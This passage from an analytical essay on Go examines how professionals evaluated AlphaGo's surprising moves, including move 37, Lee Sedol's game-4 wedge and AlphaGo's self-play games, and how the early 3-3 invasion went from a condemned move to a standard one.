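Ke called AlphaGo "too perfect" that day. No number of wins against people could prove that it was perfect, and DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, soon provided evidence that it wasn't. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* reports that Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, so the program that people couldn't beat was still making enough mistakes to lose most of its games to a better one.

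Games without a handicap also stop showing how large a gap is once one side wins nearly all of them, and handicap games measure it better. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Kwon Jun-young (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*, reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, winning the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points. Lantz, in *Go lives*, describes two stones as only a slight advantage, roughly equal to one extra move at the start.

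Three games are too few to measure the gap exactly, and Shin has had strong programs to study with, which nobody had in March 2016. But if a top professional makes about 110 moves in a game and falls behind KataGo by roughly the value of one move, most of his moves must be nearly as good as the program's. Small differences per move can therefore produce a wide gap in results, and a professional could easily be right about a particular move and still lose to the player who made it.

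### Moves that lose points on purpose

Some of the moves that looked like errors did lose points. AlphaGo played these slack moves because it was already winning and a bigger margin didn't matter. For example, one of its creators said that AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. To a professional counting territory, that choice looks like a loss of 18.5 points.

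A professional can be right that a move loses points, and AlphaGo can still be right to play it, because the professional is measuring points and the program is measuring its chance of winning. AlphaGo gives up points when it estimates that a quieter line leaves fewer ways to lose, but that estimate can be wrong.

Move 167 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators thought it was a blatant mistake. An Younggil later suggested that it might be better to understand a slack-looking move by AlphaGo as "a declaration of victory". Strong human players also simplify when they're ahead, but they rarely give away so much, because a comfortable margin protects them from their own later mistakes.

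Professionals got used to AlphaGo's giveaways and simplifications. When it gave away points in the endgame in Seoul, commentators thought that Lee was back in the game. A year later, during Ke's second game in Wuzhen, Redmond noticed that AlphaGo was simplifying the position. He treated this as a hint about who was ahead and called it a bad sign for the human player.

The final margin is therefore also an unreliable guide to how close a game against AlphaGo was. Ke lost by half a point, the narrowest possible margin, but Sun points out that AlphaGo chose the surest route to victory, and doubts that Ke ever had a chance.

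The idea of the slack move can explain an AlphaGo error only if the program already had a lead to protect. Without that condition, people could excuse almost any error in a game AlphaGo went on to win as safe play. Move 37 came early in an even game, so the explanation doesn't apply, and the move has to be judged on its own merits.

### Game 4 and the move that shouldn't have worked

On Sunday, 13 March 2016, Lee won the fourth game, and this time the unexpected move credited with the win was his. He took territory around the edges, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence in the middle, and planned to break into it late. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that the next day Redmond compared this to the style of Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master, and remarked that Lee had been trying the strategy since the second game but that it hadn't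 worked until the fourth. Anyone judging the strategy by results would have rejected it after the second game, only to approve of it three days later.

After 77 moves AlphaGo was ahead, by roughly ten points according to Go Magic. Lee then played a wedge at L11, pushing a stone in between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo answered at K10. Its position collapsed over the next couple of dozen moves, and it resigned after move 180.

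Move 78 drew immediate praise. Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win, as quoted in American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Gu Li called it a divine move, and Maddison says professionals also called it "God's Touch".

Some professionals doubted the wedge early on. Kim Myungwan and a fellow professional known as Haylee were commentating for the American Go Association. A viewer wrote in the thread opened by apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, that from what he had seen of their stream, they couldn't find a way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. The correct answer was L10, directly below the wedged stone and next to K10, where AlphaGo played. Solomon, an amateur 5-dan, linked in the same thread to the parts of Gu Li's and Ke Jie's streams where they discussed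 the move, and noted that neither looked at L10. Another poster added that An Younggil had said he didn't see it either while watching.

Redmond changed his mind within a day. On Monday he told Garlock that he had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that move 78 didn't work. Somehow it had prompted a fatal mistake by AlphaGo. He and DeepMind's researchers had gone over that mistake on Sunday night and again at breakfast.

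This reassessment differed from the one that followed move 37. Professionals came to reject a move that had won the game, and they could point to the reply that refuted it, L10. Anyone strong enough could play out that reply and check. Because the argument didn't depend on who won, it was better evidence about the move than the result was.

Analysis by later programs mostly supports them. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a site that analyses games with KataGo, reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. Go Magic also says that Black was still comfortably ahead after the wedge and that, objectively, it shouldn't work. DeepMind had reached the same view by June 2016. According to an article on AlphaGo carried by O'Reilly, Aja Huang said in a talk that month that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program would now keep Black's advantage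 after move 78.

An experiment with Leela Zero, described in the forum post *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero*, produced messier results. Before move 78, the program gave Black a win rate above 80%. The poster had it search about five million simulated lines for White's best move, and the search never included L11. After he played L11 for it, Leela Zero made the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83. He then had the program play both sides to the end, searching about two million lines per move, and White still didn't win.

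If that is right, AlphaGo could have recovered from its first wrong answer, and its later moves did the serious damage. But a single game is limited evidence. luigi (2018), discussing the experiment on another forum, also understood that Leela Zero doesn't find L10. A program that misses the best reply to a move isn't ideal for evaluating that move, so the KataGo review is better evidence.

Whether move 78 was brilliant depends on what Lee could have done instead. If White was already losing, every move would have lost against perfect replies, so the sensible choice was the one most likely to draw a mistake from AlphaGo. Solomon made a similar argument. He first suspected that the wedge was a bluff, but withdrew the word because he thought the move was also White's best try.

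Lee's own account mostly supports the view that the move was a bluff. In a memoir published years later and summarised in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he writes that he wouldn't have played the move against a human and meant it to make the computer miscalculate. He felt that he had cheated, so he played the fifth game without such tricks, and lost. On a Korean talk show in 2020, reported in Kim Seul-gi's *Lee Sedol*, he attributed his win to luck. The move was a superb guess about AlphaGo's weaknesses but a poor guide to how White should play such a position against an opponent who answers well.

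### Odd moves that really were errors

Maddison says AlphaGo had estimated about a one-in-ten-thousand chance that Lee would play the wedge at L11. With a probability that low, it can have examined very few lines that included the move before Lee played it. According to a chart posted in the forum thread, it then took about its usual minute to reply, and took longer only at move 87.

WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that, according to Demis Hassabis on Twitter, AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but did not detect it until about move 87. At move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. For about eight moves, then, a program stronger than nearly everyone watching produced badly wrong estimates of who was winning.

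AlphaGo's play became strange after move 87. Daum's same-day report, *Lee Se-dol wins first victory against AlphaGo*, describes it leaving the centre undefended and putting stones in "inexplicable places" elsewhere. Ormerod thought that moves 87 to 101 were typical of programs that choose moves by simulated play. A program designed only to win, regardless of margin, plays oddly when it is behind, much as it does when it is ahead. If nearly every sensible line loses by a little, it may choose one that loses by a lot unless the opponent overlooks something obvious. A human who is ten points behind usually plays solidly and waits for a mistake, but AlphaGo gave up more points on threats that Lee was never going to miss.

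Lee told reporters afterwards that AlphaGo had shown "some kind of bug" when it faced unexpected positions (The Korea Times, 2016). That is a fair description from an opponent's point of view, although the program was working as DeepMind had designed it to and had evaluated the position incorrectly.

The commentators had trouble recognising AlphaGo's errors. ZME Science (2016) reports that they saw several unusual moves they would normally have called mistakes, but held back because AlphaGo had played extremely unusual moves before and won. Professionals had been too quick to doubt a strange move three days earlier, but AlphaGo's wins had since made them reluctant to question even a whole series of strange moves until Hassabis confirmed that something had gone wrong.

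Their caution made sense in general, as the invented table above shows. After three wins, about 31% of AlphaGo's surprising moves would still be mistakes. But that figure is an average, and errors tend to cluster, because a program that has misjudged a position is likely to keep choosing moves that depend on the same misjudgment. In the fourth game, the commentators could see that AlphaGo was playing stones that did nothing and that the centre needed defending. Their professional judgement was a better guide to those moves than AlphaGo's record.

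## AlphaGo's own evaluations and its games against itself

Match results are poor evidence about single moves, but AlphaGo also evaluated moves individually. Its policy network gave a probability to every move it considered, and its search gave a win rate to each move it tried. In March 2016 hardly anyone outside DeepMind could see these numbers. Over the next two years DeepMind published some of them, along with about 140 games that AlphaGo had played against itself or other versions of itself.

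### One in ten thousand

The number most often cited for move 37 is one in ten thousand. A programmer had told Redmond by the next day that the move's initial probability was tiny, but the exact figure comes from a post on Google's blog at the end of the match, in which the DeepMind team wrote that its data gave the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of "being played by a human". This figure is neither AlphaGo's chance of winning with the move nor a sign that the program rated the move badly.

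The figure is almost certainly the P in the search formula, the policy network's prediction of what a person would play. The position had probably never come up before, so the network extrapolated from similar-looking positions rather than from a count of how often people had played P10 there. With 36 stones on the board, Black had 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would pick P10 about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate was about thirty times lower, which means that strong players actively avoid such moves.

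Moves this unlikely are more common as a group than individually. If 200 of the empty points each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a human would play one of them 2% of the time. The same post also gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's wedge in the fourth game. Professionals soon refuted that move, so the probability can't be used to judge which of the two was good.

A move that starts so low can still come out on top of the search. Apart from the one in ten thousand, the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a normal-looking move has a probability of 40%, that other ordinary moves share nearly all of the remaining 60%, and that every move looks equally good at first, with a win rate of 50%. The search follows the move with the highest Q + u. Written out more fully than before, the bonus is

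u = c × P × √n / (1 + N),

where n is the number of lines searched so far from this position, N is the number that went through the move in question, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores, here 2.5.

1. While all the moves look equally good, only the bonuses differ, and the search spreads its lines in proportion to P. The normal move gets about 4,000 of the first 10,000 lines. The odd move gets its first at around the ten-thousandth.
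2. That line leads to a position that the value network and the rollout together rate at 53%. By now the search has tried the normal move so often that its bonus is down to 2.5 percentage points, for a total of 52.5. The odd move is ahead, so it gets the next line too, and the one after that.
3. Each further line tests the odd move against more of the opponent's replies. If the search found a good reply, Q would fall and the odd move would lose its place. In this example it stays at 53%.
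4. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most lines.

| Lines searched | Normal move | Other ordinary moves | Odd move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 4,700 | 7,100 | 8,200 |
| 100,000 | 10,500 | 15,800 | 73,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 33,300 | 50,000 | 916,700 |

The first evaluation of a move strongly affects how soon the search returns to it. If the odd move had first been rated three points worse than the other moves instead of three points better, the search would not have returned to it until about its 93,000th line.

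Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, similarly argues that move 37 must have had a very high Q, and that this must have come from the value network because the rollout policy had learned from human games. That is plausible but not certain. A rollout is scored by how the simulated game ends, however unnatural the move that led there, so rollouts could also have favoured move 37.

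Bailey answers no to the question in the title. Training and search both involve chance, so another copy of AlphaGo might never have learned to value such moves, and even the copy in Seoul might never have tried P10. But the move was not purely chance, since KataGo would have played it too after making one other exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

### What the developers could see

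Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, watched the first game in Seoul beside Demis Hassabis and David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher. Silver had seen the program's evaluations, which DeepMind's engineers were following in a technical room. When Chouard asked how the game was going, Silver whispered, "It's looking good". About three hours in, Hassabis was passing his phone round to smiling Google executives. Chouard (2016) writes in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* that towards the end Redmond was still calling the game "very close", while Hassabis frowned and shook his head, and that Lee then resigned.

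Hassabis was right about who would win, but that doesn't make Redmond wrong. Commentators who call a game close usually mean that the score is close, and late in a game even a two-point lead can be almost certain to last. Silver said afterwards that, judging from the statistics, Lee had pushed AlphaGo to its limits.

AlphaGo's private evaluation and the expert commentary differed again the next day, in the second game. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo through the last part of the game, while the commentary cited there had Lee ahead at times. In the fourth game, it was AlphaGo's evaluation that was misleading, because it was slow to reflect the program's own mistake.

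In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's published commentary, Fan gives AlphaGo's estimated win rate in the fifth game as 56% after move 26, above 70% after move 68, 76% after move 80, 84% after move 90 and 92% after move 144. Lee played on until move 280. At move 68, when AlphaGo's estimate was above 70%, Fan thought Lee was just as pleased with his own position.

In the fight that began with move 48, the move Redmond criticised, AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for Lee's move 59 and lost a whole group of stones. This looked like another blunder. But when Fan studied the data, he found that the win rate had barely changed, and he concluded that the program had not been confused in the way it was in game four. He still called the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. However, he pointed out that AlphaGo's next move, 60, would have failed earlier and now worked, because the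 dead stones could come back to life in one of the variations.

The steady win rate is less reassuring than it seems, because AlphaGo plays the move its search favours, so its estimate seldom drops because of its own move. The estimate drops when the opponent's replies turn out better than the search predicted, and in game four the drop took about eight moves to appear. The later rise to 92% is better evidence that AlphaGo could take the loss and still win, though Lee contributed to that rise. Fan thought that move 79, a retreat to safety, was perhaps the move Lee regretted most in the match.

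AlphaGo's developers were no quicker than the commentators to explain move 37. Marc Lanctot, one of the developers, watched the second game with colleagues in London, where Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology well, was explaining the moves to the room. In his account for *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Lanctot recalls that Baker was taken aback and paused, then said he wouldn't expect the move in a human game. Many in the room could not explain it, and they spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

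### What DeepMind released

| Date | Release | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang | The 5 games against Lee and 3 self-play games |
| From 27 May 2017 | Self-play games, after the Ke Jie match | 50 games |
| July 2017 | Self-play games with more thinking time | 5 games |
| October 2017 | Games published with the AlphaGo Zero paper | 83 games |
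| 11 December 2017 | AlphaGo Teach, an opening tool with win rates | About 6,000 opening sequences and 370,000 positions |

*AlphaGo*, a web page that collects the program's game records, dates the first three self-play games to 29 February 2016, nine days before the match with Lee. AlphaGo had five seconds a move in two of them and one to two minutes in the third. Of the 83 games from October 2017, AlphaGo Zero played 43 against itself, 20 against the version that beat Lee and 20 against Master.

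The 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself are not a random sample. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) calls them a "special set" that DeepMind believed to contain many new and interesting ideas. DeepMind showed some of them to a handful of professionals in Wuzhen before publishing them. Shi Yue, a world champion, said they were how he imagined games from far in the future, and Gu Li said players could learn many things from them.

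In the same announcement, DeepMind promised a teaching tool, which it released that December. It took the opening sequences from 231,000 human games and the 75 games AlphaGo had played against people, as SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) reports. According to a Facebook post by Aja Huang, which pookpooi copied into *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, the Master version of AlphaGo extended each opening by 20 moves, producing about 20,000 variations, and searched 10 million simulated lines for every win rate and recommended move. Each search took nearly ten minutes, so one machine would need about seven years to search all 370,000 positions.

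Users could compare the moves people played with the moves AlphaGo recommended, each shown with a win rate for Black. DeepMind warns in the help text that the recommended move doesn't always have the highest win rate. Each win rate comes from a separate, partly random search, and repeating the search might pick a different move of similar value, so small differences mean little. In pookpooi's thread, one user thought that common human moves were only about one percentage point below AlphaGo's first choice, and another guessed that even four points was within the margin of error.

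The human moves in the AlphaGo Teach tool aren't necessarily professional ones. After the first two recommended moves, the tool lists 11 human replies. A poster in *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* searched about 90,000 professional games for the same position and found 21 replies. One of the tool's 11 was not among them, and he inferred that most of the games behind the tool were amateur ones. A claim that AlphaGo rejected a professional habit therefore needs evidence from outside the tool that professionals had that habit.

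Professionals started using AlphaGo Teach immediately. Yicai Global's *DeepMind Unveils AlphaGo Teach to Inspire Players to Explore Ancient Game* reports that Ke Jie wrote that he would learn the game from scratch, and Zhou Ruiyang that players had better forget their fixed sequences. Chang Hao, another world champion, was more guarded, saying that the tool might not be the standard answer but gave players a vast space to explore.

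Two weeks later Ke won a title match and complained that his opponent had memorized the tool's variations, according to an interview translated in *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, a thread by luigi, djhbrown and colleagues. Ke used to get ahead in the opening, but now he couldn't. In the fifth game he tried mixing moves from a different program with his own ideas, and he wasn't impressed with the result.

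### What AlphaGo Zero did with the joseki

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was the closest thing to a second opinion that DeepMind could offer. The stronger of its two published versions trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says it discovered all the joseki that humans play over those 40 days. "All" is probably imprecise, since there is no complete list of joseki to check against. Zero then began to discard some of them in favour of sequences that people didn't know.

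Silver's example of a discarded joseki is the knight's move pincer, where a player answers an approach to his corner by squeezing the approaching stone from the other side. He says professionals then studied Zero's own joseki, which became the new norms in top-level competition.

Zero had no human games to copy, so it found the joseki it shares with human players independently. The sequences are more likely to be sound because two very different methods produced them, centuries of human play and days of Zero's training. The same reasoning applies to unconventional moves. The AlphaGo version that played Lee had started from human games, and its unconventional moves might have been accidents of that data or of the training that followed. An accident is less likely if Zero also plays the move.

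The joseki that Zero dropped are also informative, because it played them for a while before favoring other sequences, rather than never finding them. They may still be perfectly good for people, since a program that plays millions of games may switch to a new sequence for a gain of half a percentage point.

Zero was only partly independent of the other versions, because the same company built them all with the same basic method and the same all-or-nothing reward. If this method handles some type of position badly, all of them may get it wrong in the same way. However, a poster in pookpooi's thread noted that Zero's opening choices differed from those of Master, the version behind the teaching tool. When two programs that both beat every human choose different moves, either one of them is wrong or the difference is too small to matter.

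The published games are also less varied than one would assume from their number. Redmond called the openings in the games between Zero and Master "pretty repetitive" in American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2017). American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017) reports that he found Zero easier to follow than one might expect, because its strong bias for territory made its overall plan relatively clear.

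### What a self-play win rate leaves out

The third 2016 self-play game shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. By move 83, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang thought White was so far ahead that they called the game "totally one-sided". Fan writes in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that when he then told them AlphaGo gave White a 51.5% chance of winning, they sighed deeply and said that in professional games, too, a player can feel sure of a huge advantage and lose it after a few soft moves.

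They accepted the number as a correction, but both judgements could have been right. The 51.5% applies to AlphaGo playing itself. If Black can hold the position only by finding thirty precise moves in a row, AlphaGo may manage it where a human would fail, so White would be well ahead in a game between two humans. Conversely, a user of the teaching tool pointed out that if only a player far above the best humans can exploit an opening mistake, people may as well keep playing it against each other.

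The same game also contains an error that both sides shared. After move 133, AlphaGo put Black's chance of winning at 53%. White then played a move at 136 that seemed to give away points, but within a few moves the evaluation had shifted to 65% for White, an 18-point drop for Black. By AlphaGo's own later evaluation, the 53% had been wrong. Fan had the impression that neither side had foreseen the move. A human opponent might have seen it coming, but a copy of the same program was likely to miss it for the same reasons, so the earlier win rate did not account for it.

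Later versions could inherit such errors. Andy Okun reported from Wuzhen that, according to Silver, the AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie had trained entirely on earlier versions' self-play games. DeepMind used those games because they were the best data available. But if the 2017 version rated a move highly after the 2016 version had done the same, the second rating added little independent evidence that the move was good.

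A win rate also doesn't explain a move, so Fan, Gu and Zhou had to work out the reasons themselves. They studied move 136 for several hours and came to believe that White needed it to avoid losing points in a later sequence. Then Zhou found a reply for Black that killed three white stones, and their explanation no longer worked. They eventually found that White could accept losing the three stones because they would still be useful as a threat.

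They made more progress with White's attachment at move 20, which Fan knew would look like a misprint to readers. Professionals analyse positions like this with a technique called tewari, in which they replay the same stones in a different order, or remove pairs of stones that cancel out, until the position resembles one they already know how to judge. Replaying one natural defence this way showed that two of Black's moves were in a plainly wrong direction. Another professional could check this argument without trusting AlphaGo. Even so, the three had reached no definite conclusion, and Fan wrote in his summary that they could not be sure the move was good.

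The professionals were also willing to disagree with the program. White's move 126 lost territory without gaining anything in return, and Fan called it a mistake, although he knew that AlphaGo tended to keep the game simple.

### The same odd move in many games

AlphaGo played move 37 only once, so professionals had a single continuation to study, the one that followed Lee's reply. They couldn't learn from it what would have happened after Q10, or whether the move would still work with one stone in a different place. The self-play games were more useful because some of AlphaGo's strange habits came up in them repeatedly.

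Counting wins in AlphaGo's games against itself isn't a good way to judge an unconventional move. If both sides play the move in the same game, one wins and the other loses, so the result doesn't show whether the move was good. This happened often with the early 3-3 invasion. Redmond remarked in American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2017) that when one AlphaGo invaded at a 3-3 point, the other frequently did too.

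Colour also distorts the count. White won 38 of the 50 games from May 2017, so almost anything White did regularly would have a good record. That win rate may not be typical of AlphaGo's self-play. Forum users cited a 45% win rate for Black, and if that were right, the chance of White winning at least 38 of 50 games would be less than 1 in 500. Perhaps DeepMind's selection favoured White's wins, or perhaps White's advantage grew when the program had more time per move.

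If AlphaGo kept choosing a move in self-play, that counts in the move's favour, because the opponent is just as strong and has learned as much about the move. If AlphaGo could find a refutation, the opponent would sooner or later play it, the move would start losing, and training would make it rarer. A move that is still common after millions of games therefore probably has no refutation that AlphaGo could find. It may still have one that AlphaGo could not find, since Lee's wedge showed that the program had blind spots.

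With a dozen examples of the same move, a professional can also compare them to see which replies AlphaGo plays most often, how it follows up, and what the surrounding stones look like when it doesn't play the move. Professionals need to know these things to play the move themselves, and the comparison can suggest a reason for it.

The "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of joseki, is an example. The usual result gives one player the corner and the other the side. Baker and Fan describe how AlphaGo often had White take territory instead and let Black build a powerful wall, an exchange most players wouldn't have considered. White then approached the wall, which could become a target if Black did not add a stone to reinforce it. This follow-up explained the exchange by showing that the wall was worth less than it looked. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, tried the line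 in a tournament game and won. A single win is weak evidence, but other players can test the explanation themselves.

When Redmond began reviewing the 50 games in public in August 2017, he already had a list of Master's habits, such as using shoulder hits to dominate the centre early. He wanted to know which of them had survived five months of further training, and he found that AlphaGo had "changed dramatically", as he said in American Go E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017). He had found Master's handling of complicated joseki less convincing than the rest of its play. By March 2019 he had reached game 29, which features AlphaGo's way of approaching a corner stone from both sides. He told viewers that he liked it and had been using it in his own games, according to American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2019).

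## The early 3-3 invasion: from condemned to standard

Redmond's use of an AlphaGo move in his own games is stronger evidence that he had changed his mind than anything he said in a commentary, because playing it could lose him games. Professionals adopted the early 3-3 invasion on a much larger scale. In 2016 they considered it a beginner's mistake, but by 2019 it was the most common corner sequence in their games.

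### Why teachers forbade it

A stone on the 4-4 point doesn't fully protect the corner, so the opponent can play at the 3-3 point and live there. The corner is small, though, and the defender builds a wall facing the centre. Early in the game, when most of the board is empty, the wall can influence a lot of it. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, writes that players would undoubtedly have ridiculed an invasion under a lone 4-4 stone, because they considered the wall worth far more than the corner.

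Sun reports that Xu Ying, a professional who commented on Ke Jie's first game in Wuzhen, said a teacher would never have let her generation play at the 3-3 point so early in a game. Yang Rong told Sun that he and his contemporaries had all tried AlphaGo's moves when they were young, and that their teachers had scolded them.

The rule had an exception when the defender already had stones along both sides of the corner, because his new wall would stand too close to at least one of them and some of its influence would be wasted. Takagawa, a Japanese champion who wrote textbooks, called the invasion premature when the defender had extended along only one side, but playable when he had extended along both. In another book he warned against invading beneath a wide extension, because the wall would raise that extension to its maximum value.

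*Early-early 3-3*, a forum discussion begun by Fairbairn (2024), discusses a 1980 title game in which Yamabe Toshiro invaded at the 3-3 point at move 12 against Kato Masao. Afterwards Yamabe asked whether he had played it too soon. Kato thought perhaps he had, but didn't criticise the move. Yamabe admitted that he had invaded mainly because he didn't know what to do in another corner.

Move 12 is early, but Kato already had stones on both sides of the corner. Another poster in the thread argues that AlphaGo's novelty was to invade before the defender had made those extensions, whatever the move number. The condemned move was therefore an opening 3-3 invasion made before the extensions. A count of 3-3 invasions that ignores the surrounding stones will include some that Takagawa would have accepted.

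### The exchanges AlphaGo left out

Baker and Fan illustrate the invasion in the bottom-left corner, with White's stone on the 4-4 point at D4. The textbook sequence has twelve moves:

| Move | Stone | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black C3 | Enters the corner |
| 2 | White D3 | Blocks Black from the bottom side |
| 3–8 | Up the left side | Black takes the corner while White builds a wall |
| 9 | Black D2 | Bends round the end of White's wall, a move called a hane |
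| 10 | White E2 | Stops Black from going any further |
| 11 | Black C2 | Connects D2 to the corner |
| 12 | White F3 | Protects the weak point at E3 |

AlphaGo stopped after move 8. Lin writes that everyone who had learned the joseki would have played its last four moves automatically, and he calls this a blind spot in Go theory.

Those moves had an obvious appeal for Black because they made the corner safe and left Black with sente, the freedom to play the next move anywhere. In AlphaGo's version, it is also Black's turn after move 8. Each of the two omitted exchanges uses one move from each side, so leaving them out doesn't gain a turn. Black gains because White never gets the stones at E2 and F3, which would seal Black in and fix the weakness in White's wall.

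In exchange, Black's corner remains slightly unsettled. Baker and Fan point out that Black can protect it by escaping up the left side or by playing the missing exchanges later. White can't prevent both with one move. According to resigning in sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), a lesson from a Go strategy blog, the invader can live even if the defender plays first in the corner, as long as the invader answers correctly. An extra move there is therefore slow for either player. Meanwhile, the invader can still slide along the bottom or aim at the weakness in the wall, and can use the free move to limit the wall's influence.

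The old judgement was less mistaken than it looks. Professionals had said that the textbook sequence gave away too much influence, and Lin, writing after the change, still thought so. But the earlier professionals had judged the first move by that sequence, which nobody had seriously questioned, and wrongly assumed that an invader had to play all of it.

Even the omitted exchanges, the hane and connection, aren't always bad, and a player who learned from AlphaGo only to avoid them would have replaced one automatic habit with another. Yamabe played them in 1980, and when Fairbairn checked the game with KataGo, its analysis supported them, presumably because Black's stones on the sides had changed the wall's value.

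This explanation is much easier to test than Fan Hui's remark that move 37 connected the earlier stones like a network. Any strong player can set up the corner with and without the last four moves, attack it, and see whether Black lives. Baker and Fan published no win rates for the two versions, but their argument doesn't depend on win rates.

### From two online games to one game in three

Master played the early invasion less often than the move's reputation suggests. Sun describes it as a regular part of Master's openings, but Redmond counted only two early invasions in the 60 games, according to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017). These are probably the two that Lin cites, move 19 of game 23, against Kim Jiseok, and move 29 of game 36, against Gu Zihao.

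AlphaGo later played the early 3-3 invasion much more often. Redmond counted about 40 in the 50 self-play games. AlphaGo played both sides, so this was about 0.4 per player per game, roughly twelve times Master's rate. Redmond said that this version would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting elsewhere.

Professionals couldn't have been copying AlphaGo's self-play games at first, because DeepMind only began releasing them on 27 May 2017. By then several professionals had already played the invasion in official games. They had seen an undefeated program play it twice in very fast games, and they had worked on the idea themselves.

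It isn't certain who tried the early 3-3 invasion first. On 10 April, Baker and Fan wrote that at least one professional had already played it in an official game, without naming the player. The earliest game Lin provides is from 27 March, between Yu Zhiying (5-dan) and Park Yeonghun (9-dan), and Yu appears to have been the invader. This may be the game Baker and Fan meant.

Lin reports that players at first gave the opponent a wall, then used their free move for an extension that restricted the wall. Li Zhe, a 6-dan, thought the invasion had a more aggressive purpose, which was to deprive the 4-4 stone of its base, the space along the edge that a group needs to be safe. On this view, the wall is a group that may need defending, and the usual approach from the side is too gentle.

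Li tried this against Li Xuanhao on 27 April, invading at move 7. At move 15 he placed a stone on the side, between the wall and White's other stones. Ten moves later, in Lin's judgement, it was hard to tell who was attacking whom. The wall couldn't make up for the territory White had lost in the corner if it was no stronger than the stones beside it.

Ke Jie adopted the move faster than anyone else. He used it in almost every official game over the next few weeks and built up a winning streak. His opponents tried different answers:

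- Lee Donghoon, on 5 May, fought for the right to play first on the side, but Ke got a stone in next to the wall anyway. Lee eventually spent a move on strengthening his own wall, and Ke played elsewhere.
- Li Zhe, now facing his own idea, took sente and closed off the lower side. The corner proved too big, Ke destroyed his centre, and Ke won fairly easily.
- Dang Yifei, on 14 May, also had to reinforce his wall, which gave Ke time to invade again.
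- Li Qincheng, on 16 May, faced the invasion at move 6, the earliest in an official game up to then. He approached Ke's stone from the side of his own wall and ended up trying to surround territory with it, which players normally consider a poor use of a wall.

Lin noticed that both players in the last of these games missed the right moment for an exchange in the corner, and attributed this to their inexperience with the shape.

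The streak is poor evidence that the invasion was good, because Ke was the strongest player in the world and had been winning before he used it. A poster in the forum thread *The Reign of Ke Jie* suggested that Ke might be winning in spite of the move, or experimenting before his match with AlphaGo. The poster also pointed out that some of the games were in the Chinese team league, where a player has less personal money and pride at stake than in a knockout final. Ke's streak ended against Tan Xiao in a game in which Ke didn't invade, but that loss is equally poor evidence for the move.

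A week after the game with Li Qincheng, Ke tried the idea against AlphaGo itself. He played on a 3-3 point twice in the opening of their first game, on 23 May, and accounts sometimes treat the two moves as one. Google describes a 3-3 move with three stones on the board, which makes it Ke's second stone. That stone took an empty corner, which is unusual but isn't an invasion. According to Sun, the commentary room gasped at move 7, when Ke invaded under one of AlphaGo's 4-4 stones.

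Ke said that he was imitating AlphaGo to find out how it would deal with its own strategy. He must have considered the invasion playable, since he had played it in official games, but seeing AlphaGo's response would also be useful to him even if he lost.

The early 3-3 invasion soon became common. According to an undated item from the American Go Association, any professional tournament will have plenty of them. The writer, who was working on a book about the invasion with the professional Yuan Zhou, adds that strong players would have laughed at the move a year earlier.

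The forum post *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019) ranks corner sequences by how often they appeared in professional games from the beginning of 2019 to 21 November. The top four were all 3-3 invasions, and another ranked ninth.

| Rank | Sequence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic 3-3 invasion | Once every 3 games |
| 2 | Another 3-3 invasion | Once every 4 games |
| 3 | Another 3-3 invasion | Once every 10 games |
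| 4 | Another 3-3 invasion | Once every 11 games |
| 5 | A 4-4 joseki | Once every 13 games |
| 9 | "Flying Knife", also a 3-3 invasion | Once every 19 games |

The compiler warns that the figures aren't exact, because players can reach the same position by different orders of moves, and the same sequence can occur twice in one game. Because of these repeats, the share of games with a basic invasion may be somewhat less than a third. The rows can't simply be added together either, since the list includes at least one sequence both with and without its follow-up. The list also doesn't separate invasions under a lone 4-4 stone from the older kind. These problems probably don't change the overall picture much, because the most common invasion occurred more than four times as often as the most common sequence of any other kind, and invasions still ranked at the top in professional play two years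 later.

### What players risked, and what they copied

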